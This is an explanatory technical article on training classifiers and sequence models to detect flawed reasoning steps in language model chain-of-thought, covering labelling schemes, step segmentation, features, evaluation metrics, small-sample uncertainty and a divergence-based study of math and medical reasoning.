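# Detecting flawed reasoning in language model outputs with classifiers and sequence models trained on step-level features

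## Reasoning chains, their errors, and what a detector is asked to find

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out its working, including intermediate results, checks and changes of plan. Writing out the working is called chain-of-thought, and developers encourage it mainly because models solve more problems that way. It also leaves a record that people can check for mistakes. Checking by hand is slow because the working on a hard problem may run to hundreds of steps, and few people have the expertise to do it. One way to automate the job is to train a small statistical model, called a *detector*, on measurements of the steps. The detector outputs a score for how likely the working is to be wrong.

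A *chain* (many papers say "trace") is all the reasoning that a model writes in one attempt at a question, up to and including the answer. A *step* is one segment of a chain. The text has no fixed step boundaries, so researchers have to choose them, and most cut at blank lines. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cuts only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, because a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code or a long derivation. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) merges neighbouring blocks until every step holds at least 400 tokens, the words or fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. Step length matters for detection because one wrong digit has much less effect on an average over 400 tokens than on an average over ten words.

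### How a model produces a step

To choose the next token, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long, and that vector is a *hidden state*. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

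p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The software samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the sampling is random, two attempts at the same question can differ.

*Entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads at one position:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Suppose a model has just written "12 + 5 =" and only two continuations have non-negligible probability. Logits of 4.2 for "17" and 2.0 for "18" give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of about 0.32. Equal logits would give 0.69, the maximum for two options. The mean entropy over a step's tokens is a typical input for a detector. However, entropy measures only the model's uncertainty, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. If it gave "18" a probability of 0.99, the entropy would be only 0.06.

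### One slip, four chains

Suppose Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook for 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A sound reasoning chain has three steps: the pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars, the notebook brings the total to 12 + 5 = 17 dollars, and the change is 20 − 17 = 3 dollars.

The second step might instead contain an error, such as 12 + 5 = 18. If the third step then subtracts correctly, 20 − 18 = 2, that single error makes the answer wrong. If the third step is also wrong, 20 − 18 = 3, the errors cancel and the answer is correct despite the flawed reasoning. The model may also correct itself by writing "wait, 12 + 5 is 17" and finish with 3, which leaves a false statement in the chain but doesn't affect the answer.

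Real chains show the same variety. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 chains that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 very hard physics questions. They judged that 130 had correct answers and sound reasoning, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had correct answers but contained a false step. In eight of those 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the answer. Only two chains had a flawed argument for the answer itself. In one of these, about a violin mute, the model said that a resonance frequency would fall because an amplitude falls, when the real cause is the mute's added mass.

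Right answers to harder problems more often come with faulty reasoning, at least from weaker models. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked reasoning chains from twelve open models. Among chains with right answers, they found errors in 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. Automatic scoring can give much higher error rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of right answers from three small models, and behind 55% on GSM8K, compared with the experts' 3.5%. ProcessBench also included chains from two of these three models, or close relatives of them, so most of the gap probably comes from the automatic score and its cut-off of 0.8.

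A model can reach a correct answer despite flawed reasoning by recalling the answer from memory or by correcting an earlier mistake. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines chains whose reasoning does not connect to their correct conclusion. When the model had to answer the same questions with no working, the correct answer was among its top candidates 83% of the time, which suggests that it had memorised benchmark answers in training. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, gives examples of both recall and self-correction, and 49.5% of its chains with at least one step unfaithful to the documents still end correctly.

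Models can correct an error without writing the correction down. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of open models. On GSM8K questions, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected it explicitly in fewer than 6%, compared with 42.7% for Qwen3-4B. In the models' chains without inserted errors, a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer was rare, at 1.9% or less. This figure is compatible with the ProcessBench rates because Phan and colleagues compared only the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer and did not check the intermediate steps.

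### Three kinds of label

A detector learns from labelled examples, and researchers use three kinds of label. A *final-answer label* records only whether the chain's last answer is correct. A *step label* records whether a given step is valid, or which step is the first invalid one. For a *rollout label*, researchers cut the chain after some step, have the model write several fresh continuations (rollouts) from there, and record the fraction that reach the right answer. The three kinds of label give different results on the four chains about Ana's change.

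| Chain | Final-answer label | First invalid step | Rollouts from the end of step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 17, 3 | right | none | nearly all succeed |
| 12, 18, 2 | wrong | step 2 | depends on how often the model notices the slip |
| 12, 18, 3 | right | step 2 | same rate as for 12, 18, 2 |
| 12, 18, "wait, 17", 3 | right | step 2 or none, depending on the rule | same rate as for 12, 18, 2 |

The three faulty chains open with the same two steps, so fresh continuations after the second step have the same chance of success in all three.

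Final-answer labels are easy to produce, because a program can compare the answer with a reference. However, the reference may itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. Final-answer labels also miss false steps in chains that reach the right answer. On the 237 physics chains, a rule that flags a chain exactly when its answer is wrong has a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (the mean of the share of faulty chains caught and the share of sound chains passed), yet it catches none of the 24 chains with a right answer and a false step. A detector trained on final-answer labels can likewise score well while missing such chains.

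Step labels identify flawed reasoning more directly, but they take far more work to produce. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 chains of olympiad mathematics for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took over 500 hours of human work. Experts also disagree about which step is wrong. In the physics study, the human annotators and a debate between language models agreed on whether a chain contained an error in 79.3% of cases, but when both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their chains, largely because no three of up to five experts agreed on a label. A detector's accuracy at naming the faulty step is hard to interpret without these figures.

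Part of the disagreement comes from different labelling rules. In the chain 12, 18, 2, the last subtraction is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Pandit and colleagues mark such a step as wrong, while the instructions to the judging model in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) exempt it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, classify it separately as an "accumulation error". ProcessBench labels only the first error, so it needs no rule for later steps like this one. The rules also differ on errors that the chain later corrects. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) marks a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix it, whereas *InT* (2026) counts an error as critical only if the chain never recovers from it. The same chain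 can therefore be a positive example in one dataset and a negative one in another.

Rollout labels require a reference answer and a lot of computing, but no human judge. They work best on the kind of case that Subhnil and colleagues describe, in which a chain starts with a valid approach, makes a sign error and follows the wrong branch to the end. The success rate is high before the sign error and near zero after it, so the rollout label and the step label identify the same step. Subhnil and colleagues also use rollouts to separate questions beyond a model's ability from chains that one step ruined. The two labels can differ when a model recovers easily. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps and invented facts into the chains of nine open models, on problems that all nine could solve, and sampled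 eight continuations each time. The models usually reached the right answer anyway, so rollout labels would mark those steps as harmless. A rollout label measures whether a particular model can still succeed after a step, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the step is true.

### Early benchmarks and later progress

Systematic collections of labelled chains are recent. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset built from four sets of general-knowledge questions. Its main part has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps. Annotators recorded whether each step was relevant, whether Wikipedia passages supported its facts and whether its logic followed from the steps before. Only 200 chains passed on every count. Missing support was the most common fault, with 77.3% of chains containing a step that the passages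 did not fully support, while 18.5% contained a logical error. The researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were factually correct. The best automatic verifier, Google's PaLM 2 judging step by step, scored 76.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives sound and faulty chains equal weight.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave five language models 2,186 chains on simple tasks such as sorting words, and asked for the first mistake in each. One chain drops a word from the list at its fourth step and still ends with the right ordering. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% accuracy, on material where people without special expertise agreed almost perfectly. They also trained an early detector. For each of five tasks, they fine-tuned a smaller version of PaLM 2 on the other four and tested it on the remaining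 one. It beat a prompted larger version on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well short of the 60–70% they estimated a model would need to benefit from correcting its chains.

Models trained to reason at length have since surpassed that result. On the same benchmark, von Recum and colleagues report 64–92% for OpenAI's o3, depending on the task, against 17–62% for GPT-4. Models still differ on harder material such as Hard2Verify, where Wang and colleagues measured 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a score that balances errors caught against valid steps accepted. On the physics chains, Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844 without seeing the reference answer, but the eight judges in that study named the exact faulty step in only 26% of faulty chains on average. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 miss the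 decisive step in about half of failed AI agent runs.

### Other ways to check a chain, and the access each one needs

Prompting a strong model to judge a chain is the main alternative to a small trained detector. The judge can explain its verdict, but this requires running a second model over everything the first one wrote. A misleading reference answer can also easily change the verdict. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges a chain's own wrong answer and called it certified, the share of faulty chains flagged was 0.659 lower than when they supplied the true answer.

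Process reward models are language models, often with billions of parameters, that developers fine-tune to score each step from its text. Many learn from rollout labels. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these labels mislead them, because a model may reach the right answer from a bad step and because the labels reflect the abilities of the model that wrote the rollouts. Process reward models also do worse on difficult material. One with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

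Confidence can be estimated without an extra model by checking whether repeated samples agree. The user runs the question many times, takes the most common answer, and treats its share of the vote as a measure of confidence. Each sample adds compute, the answers must be easy to compare, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer gets a high confidence score. Asking the model how sure it is takes less compute, but Subhnil and colleagues note that models often state high confidence in wrong answers.

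All of these methods can work from text alone, as can a small detector that uses word counts or the kinds of moves in a chain. Computing entropy requires token probabilities. Commercial services may withhold these or return them only for the few most likely tokens, and some show a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Reading hidden states requires access to the running network, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most experiments with detectors therefore use open-weight models, often small ones. Subhnil and colleagues, for example, chose Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters partly because it offers open weights at two sizes. Companies that run closed models have full access to them and could train the same detectors on their own systems.

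## Building, tuning and scoring a detector

Researchers build nearly all of these detectors in the same order. They split each chain into steps, measure every step, and train a small model to turn the measurements into a score. Then they choose a threshold above which the score counts as a warning, and test the detector on chains not used in training.

### Cutting and measuring the steps

*TRACES* (2026), a study of when to stop a model's reasoning early, describes four kinds of rules for splitting a chain of reasoning into steps. The simplest cut at every token or sentence. Others cut at blank lines or have a second model divide the finished text. Dynamic rules have the reasoning model write a marker before each step, or cut where its entropy changes.

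Step markers make parsing easy but change what the model writes. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, told their models to begin each step with "Step" and a number, and retried up to five times when the output had no identifiable final answer. Retrying keeps badly formed chains out of the data, and those chains may be wrong more often than the rest.

The number of steps in a chain depends on the problems and on the rule used to cut the chain. With cuts at blank lines, one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in *TRACES* averaged 14 steps per chain on GSM8K, 95 on the harder MATH500 and 469 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) cut the same 100 chains in two ways, which gave 112 steps per chain with cuts at blank lines and 182 with cuts at sentences. Sentences were more likely to contain a single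 kind of mental move (89%, against 73% of paragraphs). *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few studies have compared cutting rules.

The rule for dividing outputs into steps has to be the same in training and in use. A detector trained on long steps, whose averages vary little, would raise too many alarms on short ones. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which merges short paragraphs into larger steps, uses the same procedure in both for this reason.

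The measurements come from token probabilities, the text or hidden states. Typical examples are a step's mean entropy, the difference between its average token distribution and that of the previous step, the number of sentences that announce a check, and the hidden state at the step's last token. The probability and hidden-state measurements depend on matching each step to the right tokens, and a mismatch produces no error message. Subhnil and colleagues found that for about half of their chains, the hidden state they had stored for the final step came from an earlier one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports that processing an already formatted prompt a second time duplicated the marker that opens the text, and that a probe on a Mistral model then performed at chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the probe's score and the layer that appeared best.

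### Models that read summary features

Chains differ in length, but many standard classifiers need a fixed number of inputs. Researchers therefore compress the step measurements into summary features. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20 per chain, including each measurement's mean, slope over the steps, largest jump between neighbouring steps and final value. Wei and colleagues use 12, of which seven describe the level and volatility of one measurement and five describe how the chain moves between types of step.

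Compressing step-level features into summary features loses information about order. Suppose the four steps of a chain have mean entropies of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The mean is 0.45, the maximum 0.9 and the final value 0.4. A chain with entropies of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 has the same three summary features, although its uncertainty peaks at the start. The slope of the best-fitting line distinguishes the two chains, at +0.12 per step for the first and −0.16 for the second. A researcher who uses summary features has to guess in advance which aspects of the order matter.

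Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for such features. It multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability that the chain is flawed:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_k x_k)))

Training looks for the weights that minimise a loss over N labelled chains, where y is 1 for a flawed chain and 0 for a sound one:

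L = −(1/N) Σ_n [y_n ln p_n + (1 − y_n) ln(1 − p_n)] + λ Σ_i w_i²

The first part, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part, an L2 penalty, discourages large weights, and λ sets its strength. The weights are easy to interpret if every feature is first rescaled to a standard deviation of one. A weight of 0.7, for example, means that a rise of one standard deviation in that feature roughly doubles the odds of a flaw, because exp(0.7) is about 2. Because the model only adds up separate contributions, it cannot represent a rule such as "high entropy is a bad sign only in long chains" unless someone supplies that combination as a feature.

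Two other classifiers can learn such combinations. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, though it allows some training chains to fall on the wrong side. A kernel function allows the boundary to curve. Boosted trees are many small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A single tree can test whether a chain has more than 40 steps and then whether its final entropy exceeds 0.5. Subhnil and colleagues got better results from boosted trees than from logistic regression on the same eleven text features, so a linear model's results can understate how much information a set of features contains.

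### Models that read the steps in order

A recurrent network processes one step at a time and keeps a vector, h_t, as its memory of the chain so far. In the oldest design, the new vector is h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1}), where x_t holds the measurements of step t, and W and U are weight matrices. This rewrites the whole memory at every step, so traces of early steps tend to fade, as does the training signal that should link those steps to the final label.

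The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, addresses this with two gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of something passes through. In the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) give in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, the update has four lines:

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1})

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1})

ĥ_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}))

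h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ ĥ_t

Here σ is the same squeezing function as in logistic regression, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate r_t controls how much of the old memory goes into ĥ_t, a candidate for the new memory. The update gate z_t then mixes the old memory with the candidate. If one entry of the memory is 0.8 and its candidate value is −0.5, a z of 0.1 gives a new value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, which is close to the old one, while a z of 0.9 gives −0.37. If z stays at 0.1, about 35% of the original value remains after ten steps. After the last step, a logistic layer turns the memory into the probability of a flaw.

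The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU and has more gates. It keeps a separate memory cell beside its output. One gate sets how much of the cell to forget, another sets how much new content to add, and a third sets how much of the cell the rest of the network can use. In a GRU, the share of old memory kept and the share of new content added must sum to one, and the whole memory is always exposed. Chung and colleagues compared both designs with a recurrent network without gates on music and speech, using about the same number of weights in each network. The gated networks clearly beat the ungated one on speech, but neither the GRU nor the LSTM came out ahead overall.

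A feed-forward network can also take step measurements as input if every chain has the same number of slots. With five measurements per step and room for 20 steps, the network has 100 inputs, and shorter chains have zeros in the last slots. Each input has its own weights, so the network can learn that a jump at step 7 is a bad sign, but it has to learn this separately for step 8. It processes all the slots at once and carries no memory from one step to the next. The network can also infer the chain's length from the empty slots, and length alone can predict errors.

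One-dimensional convolutional networks and transformers are also common. A one-dimensional convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence, so it can detect the same local pattern anywhere. A transformer lets every step draw directly on other steps. Subhnil and colleagues train both causal and bidirectional transformers. In a causal transformer, each step draws only on itself and earlier steps, so the detector can run while the model is still writing. A bidirectional transformer also uses later steps, so it needs the finished chain.

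Training a model to score every step requires a label for every step. When only the final answer is labeled, developers usually copy that label to every step. The score after step t then estimates the chance that a chain beginning with those t steps will reach a correct answer. It does not directly measure whether step t is valid. Copying also gives long chains more influence, because a chain of 40 steps contributes as many terms to the loss as ten chains of four steps.

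### Padding, class weights and overfitting

Sequence models train on batches of chains, and all the chains in a batch must have the same length. *Padding* fills the shorter ones with zeros, and a *mask* marks which positions are real so that the model can leave out the rest. Without a mask, a chain with ten steps of entropy 0.6, padded to 20 steps, would appear to have a mean entropy of 0.3. Very long chains need to be shortened. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) keep only the last 2,048 token values of each chain and pad shorter chains on the left, so that the ends of all the chains line up.

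Flawed and sound chains are rarely equally common, and a model can reach a low loss by mostly predicting the larger class. *Class weights* counter this by multiplying each chain's loss by a factor that is larger for the rarer class. A common choice is the total number of chains divided by the number of classes and by the size of the chain's class. With 30 flawed and 70 sound chains, the weights are 1.67 and 0.71. The weights also change the odds that the model learns, so a group of chains of which 30% are flawed will get a score of about 0.5. The scores therefore need to be corrected before they can be used as probabilities.

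*Overfitting* is a bigger danger for sequence models than for logistic regression, because they have many more weights. A logistic model on 20 features has 21 adjustable numbers. A GRU with five inputs and a memory of 64 entries has about 13,000, and the transformers of Subhnil and colleagues have over 15 million. A data set may contain only a few hundred chains, and a model with that many weights can memorise them, including their accidental patterns, and then fail on new ones. The usual symptom is a higher loss on the test data than on the training data. In the experiments of Chung and colleagues, the GRU's average loss on one speech data set was 0.38 on the training data and 0.88 on the test data.

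Dropout and early stopping are often used with the L2 penalty to limit overfitting. *Dropout* switches off a random share of the network's units at each training update, so that the network cannot rely on any single one. *Early stopping* monitors the loss on separate validation chains and ends training when the loss has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, called the patience. The patience has to suit the length of the run. Freja and colleagues allow up to 100 passes with a patience of 50, so none of their runs could stop in the first half.

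The strength of the penalty, the dropout rate and the learning rate (the size of each training update) are *hyperparameters*, which training does not set. Researchers choose them by training many versions of a model and comparing the results on validation chains. A grid search tries every combination from a list. A random search draws combinations at random, as Chung and colleagues did with ten learning rates per model. A Bayesian search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Freja and colleagues used all three for their classical models. In the logistic models they selected, the setting that loosens the L2 penalty ranges from 0.0001 to 10 across their data sets.

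### Splitting the data

A fair test needs three separate sets of chains. The training set determines the weights, the validation set determines the hyperparameters and the threshold, and the test set supplies the reported score. If a question has several chains, they should all go into the same set. Otherwise a detector can learn to recognise the question and recall how its other chains ended. Liu and colleagues sampled 128 chains for each of 1,200 questions and split the questions into 600 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

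Splitting chains at random nearly always breaks this rule. If each question has four chains and 70% of all chains go into training, the probability that none of a held-out chain's three siblings is in the training set is 0.3³, or about 3%. Subhnil and colleagues tried such a split for comparison, and 97.6% of the held-out chains shared a question with the training set. The detector's overall score rose by less than 0.01, but at the smaller model size, the gap between its miss rates for two types of failed chain grew from 0.037 to 0.085. A small change in the overall score is therefore weak evidence that leakage is harmless.

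Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* uses a data set in which every example comes in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that matches the test version to its twin predicts the wrong label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a random split, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.56 when each pair stayed together. Using the lower figure to choose a layer would have been misleading.

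Separate questions can also be too similar to put in different sets. In the arithmetic puzzles of *ChainSearch* (2026), the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Two puzzles that differ in one given number can have almost the same solution, so all puzzles with the same target go into the same set.

The test set must not be used to make any choice about the detector, because the best of many noisy scores is partly the result of luck. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true score of 0.75, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best measured score would be about 0.84 on average. In practice the versions are tested on the same chains, so their errors are similar and the inflation is smaller, but some remains. Choosing the threshold on the test set inflates the score in the same way. Wei and colleagues follow the standard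 procedure, using 70% of chains for training, 10% for choosing the threshold and 20% for the final test. This gives them about 80 validation chains in most cases. Where wrong answers are rarest, at 16% of chains, only about 13 of the 80 have one, so the threshold is imprecise even though it was chosen without the test set.

### What the scores mean

Suppose a test set has 100 chains, 30 of them flawed. A detector flags 35 chains, and 24 of those are flawed. It therefore raises 11 false alarms, misses six flawed chains and correctly passes 59 sound ones. The most common measures are all calculated from these four counts.

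*Accuracy* is the share of all chains that the detector classifies correctly. *Recall* is the share of flawed chains that it flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. *Balanced accuracy* averages recall and the share of sound chains passed. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one. The table compares the detector with two rules that do not use the chains.

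| Measure | Detector | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83/100 = 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | (24/30 + 59/70)/2 = 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision for "flawed" | 24/35 = 0.69 | 0.30 | undefined |
| Recall for "flawed" | 24/30 = 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| F1 for "flawed" | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0 |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.87 | 0 | 0.82 |

The same 100 decisions give an F1 of 0.74 if "flawed" is the target class and 0.87 if "correct" is. Either score means little without its floor, which is the F1 from putting every item in the target class. The 0.74 for "flawed" is well above the 0.46 from flagging everything, but the 0.87 for "correct" is only slightly above the 0.82 from flagging nothing. The floor rises with the target class's share of the data. In one of Wei and colleagues' data sets, about 83% of the chains have wrong answers, so flagging every chain gives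 an F1 of about 0.91. All six methods in their comparison score 0.90 there, which is no evidence that any of them works.

Precision also changes when a detector moves to a setting where flaws are rarer. If the detector in the example keeps its recall of 0.80 and its false-alarm rate of 16% (11 out of 70), but only five chains in 100 are flawed, it catches four of them and raises about 15 false alarms. Precision falls from 0.69 to 0.21 and F1 from 0.74 to 0.33, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.82.

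All these measures depend on a threshold, but *ROC-AUC* does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed chain scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. If three flawed chains score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the flawed chain scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.78. A detector no better than chance gets 0.5. ROC-AUC is named after an equivalent definition, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Liu and colleagues prefer it to accuracy because accuracy depends on a single threshold. In most test sets, the pairs mainly combine chains from different questions, so part of a high ROC-AUC can come from telling hard questions from easy ones.

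The *area under the precision-recall curve* summarises precision across all levels of recall. A useless detector scores about the same as the share of flawed chains, 0.30 in the example. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when one class is much rarer, because readers misjudge what a low false-alarm rate means. In the case with five flawed chains in 100, a false-alarm rate of 16% may look acceptable on a ROC plot, yet nearly four in five flags are wrong. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors across data sets with different shares of flawed chains, but the precision-recall area better reflects what a person checking the flags will find.

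A detector has good *calibration* if its scores match how often chains are flawed, so that about 70% of the chains that score 0.7 turn out to be flawed. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts chains into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of flawed chains, weighting bins by the number of chains they hold. Subhnil and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. They also apply *temperature scaling*, which divides the detector's raw output by one number, fitted on held-out chains, before converting it to a probability. This makes all the scores more or less extreme without changing their order, so ROC-AUC stays the same. Good calibration does not make a detector useful. One that gives every chain in the example a score of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two chains apart.

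### How few chains are too few

A score on a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on the rarer class. Hanley and McNeil published an approximate formula for the standard error of ROC-AUC in 1982. For an AUC of A, with n_1 flawed and n_0 sound chains, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_1 − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_0 − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_1 n_0)

where Q_1 = A/(2 − A) and Q_2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The table applies it to a detector with a measured ROC-AUC of 0.82. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on each side.

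| Flawed chains | Sound chains | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 700 | 0.016 | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.051 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.083 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 97 | 0.150 | 0.53 to above 1 |
| 3 | 997 | 0.149 | 0.53 to above 1 |

With three flawed chains, the result could come from a nearly useless detector or a perfect one. Adding 900 sound chains makes almost no difference, since every comparison still involves one of the same three flawed chains. *Resolving power* (2023) finds the same pattern with this formula, and an especially large error when only 1% of cases are positive. The intervals in the table may be too narrow. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the original formula tends to underestimate the variance and assumes that no two scores are tied.

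An interval that runs past 1 also shows that the method is failing. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) examined the problem for credit ratings, where defaults are rare. Intervals of this type worked reasonably well with ten defaults but not always with five. With 20 defaults or fewer, the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, gave intervals that were too narrow.

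F1 is just as unstable. If a test set has three chains of the target class, a detector that finds all three and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.86. If it misses one of the three, its F1 drops to 0.67, so a single chain can account for a difference of 0.19 between two detectors.

Chains from the same question are not independent, so counting chains can exaggerate the size of a test set. Subhnil and colleagues account for this by resampling whole questions in their bootstrap. Before testing their probes, they also decided that a probe must beat the best alternative by at least 0.05 in ROC-AUC, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero.

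Many papers instead report how much a score varies when the detector is retrained from different random starting points. That figure leaves out the variation due to which questions happened to be in the test set. When Liu and colleagues used their detector to choose among sampled answers to 300 GSM8K questions, accuracy was 0.941 with a standard deviation of 0.0015 over five training runs. The standard error from testing on only 300 questions is about 0.014, roughly nine times as large.

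## Classical and recurrent models compared on divergence between steps: the EvalQReason study

Summary features lose most of the order of the steps. To see whether reading the steps in order helps, Freja and colleagues trained classical and neural detectors on the same measurements in EvalQReason, published in February 2026. The measurements describe how much a model's word probabilities change from one step to the next. They conclude that these changes separate right from wrong answers in mathematics but hardly at all in medicine, and that detectors reading the steps in order do much better than classical ones. They also report four scores for every detector, which is enough to estimate how many test chains each result is based on.

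### From token probabilities to divergence

Freja and colleagues average the language model's token distributions over all positions in a step, so each step gets a single distribution regardless of its length. They then add 0.0000001 to every entry to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "add", "equals" and "wait", and the first step has two tokens. The model gives the words probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) at the first position and (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) at the second, so the average for the step is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The second step averages (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the third, which changes course, averages (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

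Five measures compare two such distributions, P and Q. The first is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is large when Q gives little probability to words that are likely under P, and swapping P and Q changes the result. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

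With natural logarithms it can't exceed 0.69. The *Hellinger distance* runs from 0 to 1 and compares square roots of probabilities:

Hellinger(P, Q) = √(½ Σ_x (√P(x) − √Q(x))²)

*Cosine similarity* treats the distributions as arrows and measures how closely they point the same way, with 1 for identical directions:

cos(P, Q) = Σ_x P(x)Q(x) / (√(Σ_x P(x)²) √(Σ_x Q(x)²))

The fifth measure, the *entropy difference*, is the entropy of Q minus the entropy of P. In the toy chain, the five measures have these values:

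| Measure | Step 1 to step 2 | Step 2 to step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.027 | 0.896 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.198 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.084 | 0.458 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Entropy difference | +0.096 | 0 |

Four of the measures detect the change of course. The entropy difference does not, because the second and third steps have the same three probabilities, assigned to different words.

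Freja and colleagues call the comparison of neighbouring steps *Consecutive Step Divergence* (CSD). They also use *Step-to-Final Convergence* (SFC), which compares every step with the last one and takes the absolute value of the entropy difference. For the toy chain, the KL values are 0.03 and 0.90 under CSD, and 1.10 and 0.90 under SFC. The last values match because both methods end by comparing the last two steps. For MathStral, one of the language models in the study, the SFC curves on Math-500 (a set of 500 competition problems) fell steadily and almost in parallel for right and wrong answers, so a model can converge as smoothly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

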